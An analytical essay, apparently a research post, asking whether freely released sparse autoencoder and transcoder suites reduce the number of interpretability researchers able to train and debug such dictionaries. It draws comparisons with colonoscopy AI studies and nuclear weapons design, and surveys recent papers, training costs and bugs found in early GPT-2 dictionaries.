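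Critics have attacked Braverman's thesis on several grounds. John Bellamy Foster, who introduced the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, lists the charges that it overstates deskilling, neglects "reskilling" and pays too little attention to workers' own experience and resistance. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, made theoretical, empirical and methodological objections, illustrating the methodological ones with the computerisation of clerical work. One complaint in *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a rereading forty years after the book appeared, is that Braverman overlooked limits to deskilling, such as the difficulty of standardising services. Anderson, Ling and Brophy, in *Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital Fifty Years On*, credit the book with inspiring fifty years of research and debate.

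A claim of deskilling has to name the skill, because researchers can lose one skill and still become more skilled overall. A researcher who doesn't spend months training dictionaries may use the time to learn how to trace circuits or to check whether a latent does what its label suggests, and may end up more skilled as a result. That would be a good answer to anyone who claimed that interpretability researchers now know less than they used to. The worry here is narrower. It is about the skill of training dictionaries, which other people's work depends on, and being better at circuit tracing does not help when a dictionary for a new model comes out full of dead latents.

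Braverman's explanation also fits dictionaries badly. In the factory, an employer divides the work to control it and pay less for it. Producers of dictionaries give them away, often with the training code, and users can still train their own. Only the outcome might be similar, if knowledge of how to make the product becomes concentrated in a few groups. Braverman observed that workers who vote on how to run a factory, but lack the technical knowledge, can only choose among the options experts give them. Someone picking a width and an L0 from a released suite is in a somewhat similar position, since the producer decided which ones to train.

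### One person, the newcomers and the field

Deskilling is a decline in how many people have a particular skill, or in how well they have it, because a tool or product does the work. The skill here is training a good dictionary on a new model, including working out what went wrong when a run gives poor results. Running a library's default settings on GPT-2 is not enough to count as having it. Someone who could have worked out why so many latents died on AlphaFold3 clearly has it, and most able trainers probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

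One person can lose such a skill. A researcher who trained dictionaries in early 2024 and has only downloaded them since would remember ghost gradients but might never have set the bandwidth of a JumpReLU dictionary. Few people can be in this position, though, because researchers have used dictionaries widely on language models only since 2023, and the first very large suite came out in July 2024. That left little time for many people to become expert before they could download dictionaries instead of training them.

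Newcomers can also fail to learn the skill. For example, a student can now download a dictionary that a student in 2023 would often have had to train. Nobody's ability has declined, so testing the same people before and after the releases would not detect this.

A field can end up with too few skilled people even if nobody who has the skill loses it, because people change jobs and subjects, and newcomers may not learn the skill. If a field had 50 people who could train dictionaries, a fifth of them left each year and nobody replaced them, about 16 would remain after five years. The worry about dictionaries is mainly about newcomers and the field as a whole.

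Deskilling is different from specialisation, in which fewer people hold a skill than otherwise would, but enough still do. Most drivers can't rebuild a gearbox, and this causes little trouble as long as there are mechanics. Deskilling also excludes people who never had the skill and never would have acquired it. A psychologist who explores latents on Neuronpedia, but would have ignored language models if that required training anything, does not reduce the number of people who can train dictionaries. Neither this psychologist nor a student who skips training because of the release can train a dictionary, but the student would otherwise have learned.

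A skill can also fall out of use because nobody needs it any more. This might happen to dictionary training if readable neurons or simple probes made dictionaries unnecessary, in which case there would be fewer people able to train dictionaries and less need for them.

### Comparing with the field that would have existed

These distinctions lead to a test. Let *T* be the number of able trainers now, *T₀* the number there would have been if nobody had released large suites, and *N* the number the field needs. The releases have thinned out the skill if

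$$T < T_0$$

and the field is short of trainers if

$$T < N$$

Suppose a field has 40 researchers able to train sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and would have had 60 without the releases. If it needs 25, the releases have produced specialisation. If it needs 50, they have deskilled the field, because without them it would have had enough. If it needs 70, it would have been short anyway, and the releases have made the shortage worse. If instead it needs 50 and would have had only 30 without the releases, they have reduced its shortage.

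We judge deskilling by comparison with *T₀*, regardless of the number of users. Releases are meant to attract users, so a successful one will almost always lower the share of researchers who can train a dictionary. That share would fall if the releases had displaced trainers, but it would also fall if they had displaced nobody and brought in many people who would otherwise have done something else.

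Comparing the number of trainers before and after a release is better, but it can mislead in both directions. A field that grew from 30 trainers to 70 might have grown to 100 without the releases, in which case they reduced the number by 30. Or the number might fall because researchers lost interest in the method, which would have lowered *T₀* as well. Releases could even raise *T*, since newcomers who start with a released dictionary may go on to train their own and check it against the released one.

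Nobody can observe *T₀*, so it has to be inferred. The most useful evidence would come from cases that differ mainly in whether a release existed. One could compare models with and without a good suite, or ask users what they would have done without a release. Their answers would also be guesses, but people usually know whether they had the computing budget to train something themselves and whether they wanted to.

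The number needed, *N*, is just as hard to pin down. It depends on how many people it takes to train dictionaries for the models people want to study next, notice when a released one is faulty, and improve the methods. A shared suite lowers *N*, since one good set of dictionaries for Gemma saves many groups from each needing a trainer. Thirty trainers spread across ten laboratories are also a more secure supply than thirty in one, because a single decision can't move them all to other work.

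### Assembly code, purification kits and two imagined fields

Most programmers can't write assembly language, which corresponds almost line by line to a processor's instructions. Compilers translate more readable languages into those instructions for them. By the test, this looks like specialisation combined with a skill that most programs no longer need, although the small share of programmers who can write assembly makes the profession look badly deskilled. Without compilers, every programmer would need assembly, but programming would be so laborious that far fewer people would do it, and the number able to write assembly might well be lower than it is now. The need for assembly has also shrunk to a few areas such as compilers, operating systems and security research.

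Every new language model needs new dictionaries, whereas one good compiler can serve millions of programmers for years because it works on programs its makers have never seen. Someone must also adapt the compiler for each new processor instruction set, but these are rare, and companies pay specialists to support them. People often train dictionaries for new models as a by-product of their research.

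Biologists who buy DNA purification kits are a closer match. Biologists used to extract DNA from cells by mixing solutions by hand, and they learned from experience to tell when a step had gone wrong. A kit replaces this with ready-made liquids, a small filter and printed instructions. A biologist who gave up the manual method and has become clumsy at it has lost an ability, while a student who has only ever used kits never gained it. More of today's biologists could probably purify DNA by hand if kits didn't exist.

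Biology isn't necessarily short of people who can work without the kits. The manual methods are in print, the ingredients are mostly ordinary chemicals, and manufacturers employ people who understand the chemistry. The kits also work on most samples that most laboratories handle. Manual skill matters for awkward samples, such as very old bones, and laboratories that specialise in those develop their own procedures. On this evidence, relying on kits is another case of specialisation. It would become deskilling if manufacturers were the only people who understood the process and they stopped caring about awkward samples. Dictionary producers could similarly drop a model or method that outside researchers still want.

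A field can have more trainers per user than another and still be the one that has lost skill. Suppose two fields each have ten able trainers, but one has ten users and the other has a thousand. The small field has a hundred times as many trainers per user. But if all ten of its users would have become good trainers without the release, the release has halved its number of trainers, from twenty to ten. If nearly all the users in the large field came because the dictionaries were free, and only eight people would have learned to train without them, the release has added two trainers there, perhaps because a few curious users went on to learn.

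The number of users still matters because it can change how many trainers a field needs. A thousand users study more models and ask for more kinds of dictionary than ten do, and a fault in a shared dictionary spoils more of their work. Ten trainers could therefore be enough for ten users but too few for a thousand. The release would then have caused a shortage by increasing the demand for trainers, not by reducing their number. This shortage would need a different remedy, since withholding the dictionaries would leave the field with even fewer able people.

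### Endoscopists after a few months with AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from a modern AI tool comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using growth-spotting software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether doctors worked with or without it.

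The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without the software and compared about three months before it arrived with three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

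Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Their study can't establish this because it had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the software. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop was largest at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

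A loss of skill alone does not easily explain another figure in the study. With the software running, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any software. Perhaps their skill had fallen and the software made up only about half of the loss. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rate with or without the software. After adjustment, the gap between the assisted colonoscopies and the earlier ones was not statistically significant, so the study leaves both explanations open. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, and also lists changes over time, the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations.

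A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without such software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

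Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds of a find ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after the software arrived. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss.

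Even if the Polish result is entirely correct, it is evidence only that individual experts can quickly get worse when a tool takes over part of their work. The likely cause is a lapse of attention, since three months is too short to forget what they learned over decades. Dictionary users might lapse in a similar way if they stopped looking at histograms because the producer supplies a table of statistics. But most of them never trained a dictionary, so the worry about dictionaries calls for comparing newcomers who learned with the tool to newcomers who learned without it. Neither study does this. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were the closest to newcomers, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and all of them used the software.

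Medicine also has a settled way of scoring the work. A before-and-after study of dictionary trainers would first have to choose one.

### Weapons designers without tests

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used nuclear weapons design to study whether a whole field could forget how to do something difficult. Their study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of the American weapons laboratories and on the history of how the ability to design weapons spread. They argued that written knowledge survives as long as the documents do, but that tacit knowledge can die out if no new generation learns it from the people who have it.

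The designers said that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Their computer models were large and detailed but only approximated what happened in a real explosion, so experienced people had to judge which parts to trust. One designer tried to write a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Few people had this judgement. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and never more than eighty, and another put the late-1980s figure nearer seventy.

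Weapon designers checked their judgement against nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Older interviewees recalled that some senior people then left and that those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one said. After testing resumed, a test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons, and they lost that confidence. By the mid-1990s the laboratories faced a permanent end to testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote of an "accidental uninvention", in which a country might keep its weapons while the people who had designed and tested them retired. Their successors would have to decide whether an unexpected change in an old weapon mattered, without ever having designed one that had been tested.

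Other countries' efforts to copy existing weapons suggest how much the documents leave out. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American design and top priority from Stalin, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to develop the original. Much of that time went on producing the material, so four years overstates the difficulty of design alone. Britain also took longer, even though British scientists had worked on the American project.

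MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that their interviewees had reasons to exaggerate the importance of judgement, because many were arguing against a ban on the tests that kept them in work. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that anyone rebuilding the skill would have the advantage of knowing that the task was possible, and could draw on related industries. The loss of skill was a forecast, since the field they observed had few experts and shrinking opportunities to practise but had not yet lost the skill.

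Their study is about the whole field, so it is more directly relevant to dictionaries than the colonoscopy studies are. It suggests that a few dozen able people can be enough for a demanding technology, which is evidence against the view that every user should be able to train a dictionary. It also suggests that a shortage of such people can stay hidden for a while, since those who remain may become more confident as they have less contact with practice. Users of a dictionary that nobody around them could have trained might trust it in the same way, though no one has tested this.

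Most of the conditions that made the weapons designers' skill so fragile don't apply to dictionaries. Training a designer took up to ten years, and researchers have trained dictionaries on language models at scale for only about three, so the field has not yet had time to lose a generation of experts. The documents are public and include working code. The equivalent of a nuclear test is a training run, which researchers are free to do and which takes little compute on a small model. Large suites take far more compute, and few groups can practise at that scale, so the comparison with weapons designers is strongest for those suites.

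MacKenzie and Spinardi could ask the two American laboratories how many designers they had. Any estimate of the number of dictionary trainers has to start from indirect signs, such as who publishes new dictionaries and who builds on other people's.

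## Who downloads dictionaries and who still trains them

The second premise is that researchers train fewer dictionaries when they can download free ones. Without a count of how many researchers train their own, the best evidence on this is the advice newcomers get, the reasons researchers give for downloading, and the cases in which others train a dictionary anyway.

### Why researchers download

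Neel Nanda, who leads the team behind Gemma Scope, updated a guide for newcomers to the field in September 2025. Nanda names four techniques that a beginner should know well enough to code on a model such as GPT-2 small: linear probes, SAEs, reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. For SAEs, Nanda adds that "you only need to write code that uses an SAE, not trains one".

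Someone who follows this advice can become a working interpretability researcher without ever training a dictionary. The advice would have made little sense in 2023, when hardly any dictionaries were available. But Nanda's advice is about what to learn first. The guide allows at most a month for the basics, followed by projects of one to five days, and Nanda expects people to notice gaps in their knowledge during research and go back to fill them. A newcomer whose project needed a new dictionary would learn to train one then, though nobody knows how many newcomers get that far.

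Researchers also download dictionaries for published work. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tested how interpretable SAEs are. They had a language model write pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, then measured how differently each latent responded to the two stories. They used 93 released SAEs and trained none themselves, which they said saved computation and allowed a fair comparison with SAEBench, an existing set of tests.

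The fairness argument would hold even if training were free. SAEBench scores already existed for 48 of the SAEs, so Gulko and colleagues could check whether their own test ranked those SAEs in the same order. The two rankings agreed on 77% of pairs. SAEs they trained themselves would have had no published scores. But relying on other people's dictionaries also limited the study. Gulko and colleagues had to leave out Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and had done best on SAEBench, because the scores they needed were missing.

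Some questions are about the released dictionaries themselves, so researchers can't answer them by training their own. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how well SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope reconstruct activations.

### Why others still train

In a rough sort of 15 papers from 2025 and 2026, ten trained their own dictionaries, two used released ones, and three used both. The sort is based on how each paper describes the origin of its dictionaries, and it excludes suites and training libraries. The counts don't show what share of the field trains its own, because most of the papers came from searches for training details, which are likely to miss papers that only load a dictionary. The reasons for training are more informative than the totals.

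| Where the dictionaries came from | Papers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2 | The study tests or compares existing SAEs |
| Released and own | 3 | The releases lacked something the study needed |
| Own, for a model outside the suites | 5 | There was nothing suitable to download |
| Own, for a new method or a new kind of dictionary | 3 | The training was the experiment |
| Own, for a language model close to one with a suite | 2 | The study needed the chat version of the model |

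The suites cover popular open language models, and researchers who study anything else usually have to train their own dictionaries. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting model. They ran it on 40 years of weather records, collected 2.39 billion activation vectors per layer, and trained several SAEs on one of its 16 layers. One latent tracked tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48 (a perfect detector scores 1), compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Strengthening that latent made the forecast storms stronger. They also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, a control they could not have downloaded, to separate what the model had learned from patterns already present in the weather data.

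Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs for medical search at the health company Doctolib. A search system of this kind turns each question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Bouchacourt and Brison added a term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{rec} + \lambda L_{NCE}$$

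Here *L_rec* is the reconstruction error, and *L_NCE* falls as a question's sparse code moves closer to the codes of its relevant documents and further from the rest. Without *L_NCE*, search became much worse on the kind of text the researchers had trained on, so even a released SAE for the same embeddings would not have suited their purpose. They followed published practice where they could, such as initializing the bias at the geometric median, and then released their own weights.

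The other three papers in this group concern cells and images. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes transcoders for every MLP layer of a model that predicts cell types. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a model's activations for aircraft images. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs for vision models and a search over learning rate and sparsity coefficient in each setting.

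These projects show that people can still train a dictionary on a new model, but not how well they can do it. The cell and aircraft projects both penalised the size of the latents' values, as early SAEs did, whereas the large suites have used JumpReLU or TopK designs since 2024. The older design may be good enough for a small study. But training their own SAE for a paper doesn't prove that researchers could work out why a run on another model had failed, which is the skill people worry they will lose.

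Researchers who study training itself can't download the dictionaries they need. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a change to how the encoder's weights depend on the decoder's, and testing it required training SAEs with that change. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) required SAEs that differed only in design or random seed, the number that fixes a run's random starting weights. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks a language model through training using crosscoders, which are dictionaries that learn from several sets of activations at once. Here the activations come from snapshots of the same model at different stages, and crosscoders have to be trained for each set of snapshots.

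Two groups trained their own dictionaries although a suite existed for a closely related model. Llama Scope covers the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but both groups studied the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used a public training recipe with its own data mix of about 35% chat, 64% ordinary text and 1% examples of misaligned behaviour. It used the SAEs only to help interpret directions found by another method. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders for the model's MLPs on a 10-billion-token dataset. The researchers found that the token marking the start of a text made training unstable, and removed it. Lieberum and colleagues had published the same exclusion a year earlier, but other groups evidently still run into the problem themselves.

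### Using both kinds

The three papers that used both released dictionaries and ones trained for the study show most directly what a release leaves out. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how switching off one latent changes the latents of the next layer, mostly using public SAEs for Pythia models. To test whether the results held across random seeds, Li trained eight pairs of SAEs "because no public release offers a second training seed". That claim is too broad, since McDougall and colleagues list extra seeds for some dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, but those are for Gemma 3 and would not have helped with Pythia.

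Li's SAEs are also evidence that a lone researcher can train a usable dictionary for a small model with relatively little data. The public Pythia-70M SAEs were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, while Li used about 200 million activations, roughly a fortieth as many. At the two layers Li studied, the public SAEs left 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and Li's left about 11% and 15.5%. Li's SAEs had an easier task, since they could use 32 latents per token and the public ones only 16.

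*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses both released and newly trained transcoders. The researchers analysed released transcoders from four sources for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which spared them training on models of up to 27 billion parameters. They trained their own JumpReLU transcoders on 400 million tokens for a comparison that required the same text and batch size as another method.

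The third paper treats a released SAE as a fixed part and changes the language model around it. When a researcher replaces a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model predicts text less well. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the SAE and added small corrections to the model. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix *W₀* computes instead

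$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + A B x$$

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices with few parameters. Training changes only *A* and *B*, and aims to make the model's predictions with the SAE in place match its original ones. After 15 million tokens of this, the method had recovered 30% to 55% of the lost prediction quality on Gemma Scope SAEs. With JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues could adjust only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier ones would have altered how many latents fire.

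To compare speeds, they also needed to see a dictionary at many points during its training, so they trained their own. Their method took about 12 hours to reach a given prediction loss on Gemma 2 2B, while an ordinary TopK SAE took 59. The release still let them test the method on far more dictionaries than they could have trained.

Teams that train dictionaries also reuse finished ones. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their base-model SAEs on the chat models' answers to real user prompts. They report that this made training converge faster and kept sparsity more stable. Outside researchers could fine-tune any released SAE in the same way, so a released suite can make it easier to practise part of the skill of training SAEs. However, fine-tuning skips the early phase of training in which many latents die, and those deaths are among the harder problems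 to diagnose.

### What a run costs

A single small dictionary costs little to train. Bloom's run on GPT-2 small in early 2024 cost $10. Published training times since then range from minutes to days, mostly on H100s, A100s or similar data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

| Date | What the researchers trained | Training tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | One SAE of 131,000 latents, as in Gemma Scope | 8 billion | About a day on eight TPUs, Google's own chips |
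| September 2025 | One crosscoder, in *Crosscoding Through Time* | About 400 million | 6 hours on one A100 |
| March 2026 | One cross-layer transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter model | 300 million | 17 hours on eight H100s |
| May 2026 | One SAE, in *Aligned Training* | 50 million | 13 minutes on one H100 |
| May 2026 | One SAE, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 300 million | 3 hours on one H100 |
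| May 2026 | One SAE, in the same paper | 1.5 billion | 12 hours on one H100 |

These runs differ in model, width and design, so the table doesn't show how prices have changed. The Gemma Scope entry is calculated from Lieberum and colleagues' rate of 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens and a total of 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a round figure for illustration, the 13-minute run costs about 65 cents and the 12-hour run $36, both of which a student can afford.

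A researcher can now also train quite a wide dictionary on one GPU. *Your LLM, Your Style* trained SAEs of 131,072 latents for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire fitted an SAE of 1,048,576 latents, the width of the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope, onto one H100 together with Gemma 2 2B. To save memory, the program stored the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 and recomputed some large intermediate results in pieces instead of keeping them all.

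The million-latent run lasted only 200 steps, which shows that training works at that width but not that the dictionary is good. Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds. At that speed, one GPU would take a little over a day to train on 500 million tokens, and 35 days to train on the 16 billion that Lieberum and colleagues used for their widest SAEs.

With the cheaper method, which uses 8-bit running averages, the SAE reconstructed the first token of each text about 23 times worse than a full-precision SAE did, because activations there are unusually large. A standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks showed almost no difference. Rounding the averages up or down at random, rather than to the nearest value, reduced the error to about twice that of the full-precision SAE. In JumpReLU SAEs, the 8-bit averages also stopped the thresholds from rising properly, which made the dictionaries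 several times less sparse than they should have been. Chanind-goodfire traced this to a single parameter and kept that one in full precision. Falling costs let more people train SAEs, but someone still has to know that the usual benchmark can miss faults like the first-token error.

Training a whole suite takes far more compute and storage than training a single SAE. Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and its saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Training one SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte of activations per second, so the team built servers that shared each stream of data among several training jobs. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Their announcement doesn't include a figure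 for compute.

### Which training a release replaces

These costs suggest that people who download a suite skip, at most, something like a few hours of training on one layer of a popular model, which most of them could have afforded.

Gulko and colleagues are a good test case. Training their 93 SAEs would have taken about 20 GPU-hours at 13 minutes each, or 279 GPU-hours at three hours each. The higher figure comes to roughly $840 at the same $3 rate, which three university researchers could probably have afforded. So the release probably replaced a good deal of training they could have done themselves. But training their own SAEs would have been much more work, and the results would have been worse for their purpose, since the narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope each trained on 4 billion tokens. Their own SAEs would also have lacked the SAEBench scores.

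How much a field loses when people skip runs like these depends on what they would have learned. The dead latents that Simon and colleagues explained hardly appeared on GPT-2, so a researcher who trains the tenth SAE on a well-studied model may not learn much. People still have to train their own dictionaries for unfamiliar models, so the projects on weather, proteins and cells are a better source of new know-how than the runs the suites replace.

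But someone who has never trained a dictionary on an easy model will probably find a hard one more difficult. Newcomers can learn what a healthy histogram looks like from small runs, which Nanda's advice lets them skip. Weather and cell researchers also have their own subjects to study and may have no interest in retraining a faulty dictionary for the next Gemma model. The second premise is therefore most plausible for newcomers who study popular language models. It is weak for researchers who invent new methods, and it fails for people whose models no suite covers.

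A release doesn't always stop other researchers from training on the same models either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) came out a month after *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) and describes another large set of SAEs for Qwen3 models, trained on 14 GPUs. These SAEs cover three places in each layer, while the Qwen team's cover only the residual stream. The later group had probably done much of the work before the Qwen team's release, so this is weak evidence that researchers ignore free suites, but it does show that more than one group can train a set of this size.

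### Who trains the suites

Only a few groups have released large suites, including Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team, the group at Fudan and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose Pythia SAEs Li used. Training methods do seem to carry over from one group to another. The second set for Qwen3 used the same JumpReLU bandwidth (0.001) and momentum setting (zero) as Gemma Scope, and the same kind of target for L0. A group with enough GPUs can apparently train its own suite largely by following the Gemma Scope papers.

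Cross-layer transcoders are harder to train, because their size grows much faster than the model's. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents of one layer help to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, explain the purpose. The same concept often appears in several layers, so a circuit diagram built from ordinary transcoders repeats it, and letting layers share latents gives a smaller diagram. The prediction for layer *ℓ′* is

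$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{dec}^{\ell'}$$

where *z_ℓ* holds the latents of layer *ℓ*. Each pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder matrix, as does each layer paired with itself, so a model with *L* layers needs *L(L + 1)/2* of them.

Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with 65,536 latents per layer. Each layer has a separate decoder matrix for itself and every later layer, which makes 136 matrices. Each matrix has 65,536 × 2,048 entries, or about 134 million, so the decoders alone have about 18 billion parameters. Ordinary transcoders of the same width would need 16 decoder matrices, with about 2 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder for a model with 32 layers would need 528.

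Including its encoders, this transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model it explains. The optimiser normally keeps two running averages per parameter. At full precision, the parameters and averages together would take about 245 gigabytes, three times the memory of an H100. Draye and colleagues therefore split the latents across eight GPUs. They also compressed the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. McDougall and colleagues had far more hardware but faced the same growth in size, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained crosscoders on only four layers.

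What a company releases also affects who can learn to train. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library, a project led by participants in its fellowship programme with Decode Research. Draye and colleagues note that laboratories such as Anthropic do not release the frameworks they use to train cross-layer transcoders. Outsiders could therefore trace circuits with the library but had to find or write other code to train the transcoders. Draye and colleagues list several open training libraries, most of which are for small models or lack tools for interpreting the result. They believe their own library is the first open one that can train on a model of a billion parameters. They report results similar to those from closed implementations, so a mostly academic team could rebuild this part of the method from published descriptions.

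The people who work at this scale are a small group. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reproduced and extended the circuit-tracing work in a joint project of Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The 18 people named in it include Nanda, McDougall and Curt Tigges, who wrote one of the training libraries that Draye and colleagues list. McDougall and colleagues also thank Tigges for help with the online demonstrations of Gemma Scope 2. Such close contact is a good way to pass on unwritten know-how, but mainly to people already in the group.

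With Gemma Scope 2, the skill of training a suite passed to a new person. Five of the paper's six authors had also written the first Gemma Scope report, and the sixth, McDougall, led most of the project. It adapted training code that Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma had mainly designed for the first suite, with significant contributions from Arthur Conmy. McDougall could therefore run a bigger suite about a year after the first, but with the original code and most of its makers in the same company. An outside group training a suite for a 27-billion-parameter model would have the published reports but much less of that help, and the team that could give it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

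## Who finds the defects in released dictionaries

The third premise is that people who don't know how to train dictionaries can't diagnose, retrain or improve them. A user may notice a problem, such as a latent that doesn't fire on a word it should. Finding the cause is harder, because the same symptom may come from the training code, the settings, the data or the user's own mistake. Someone then has to retrain the dictionary without the fault, and may have to invent a better method if no setting of the old one avoids it.

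Researchers have found several faults in public dictionaries. Their accounts usually show who found each one and whether those people had trained dictionaries themselves.

### Two faults in the GPT-2 release

Bloom used ghost gradients to revive dead latents when training the SAEs for GPT-2 small. A dead latent's encoder outputs a negative number *z* on practically every token. These SAEs used the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and has a slope of zero there, so a dead latent gets no gradient. For dead latents, the ghost term replaces the ReLU with exp(*z*), whose slope is never zero. At *z* = −2, its value and slope are both about 0.14, enough to gradually turn the encoder towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct.

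The code behind *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* computed exp(ReLU(*z*)) instead. For any negative *z* this equals exp(0) = 1, so its slope is zero. The term Bloom had added to correct the encoders of dead latents therefore had no effect on them.

This did not show up in the summary statistics. In six of the 12 layers, every latent was alive. Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57. Bloom gave ghost gradients much of the credit for the small number of dead latents. But Bloom had also halved the number of latents, which tends to leave fewer dead ones, and this hid the failure of the ghost term.

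A reader reported the mistake in Bloom's ghost gradient code within a day. Bloom then ran comparisons and found that the SAEs were still quite good, but that a correct ghost gradient term left fewer latents dead. Bloom doesn't name the reader, so we can't tell whether that person had ever trained a dictionary. The mistake was in a single expression, and someone who understood the purpose of ghost gradients could find it by reading the training code, but not from the weights alone.

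The same SAEs had a second fault, which took longer to explain. A commenter who had released dictionaries for Pythia models tested two of the 12 SAEs with separate evaluation code. L0 matched Bloom's figure, but the model's prediction loss was much higher, and the commenter thought the bug was equally likely to be on either side. They and Bloom considered padding tokens, the wrong layer, a different dataset and a mishandled bias, but none of these explained the difference. Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found that the SAEs became much worse after the 128th token. Bloom had trained and tested them on passages of 128 tokens, while the commenter had used longer ones. After cutting the passages to 128 tokens, the commenter reproduced Bloom's results.

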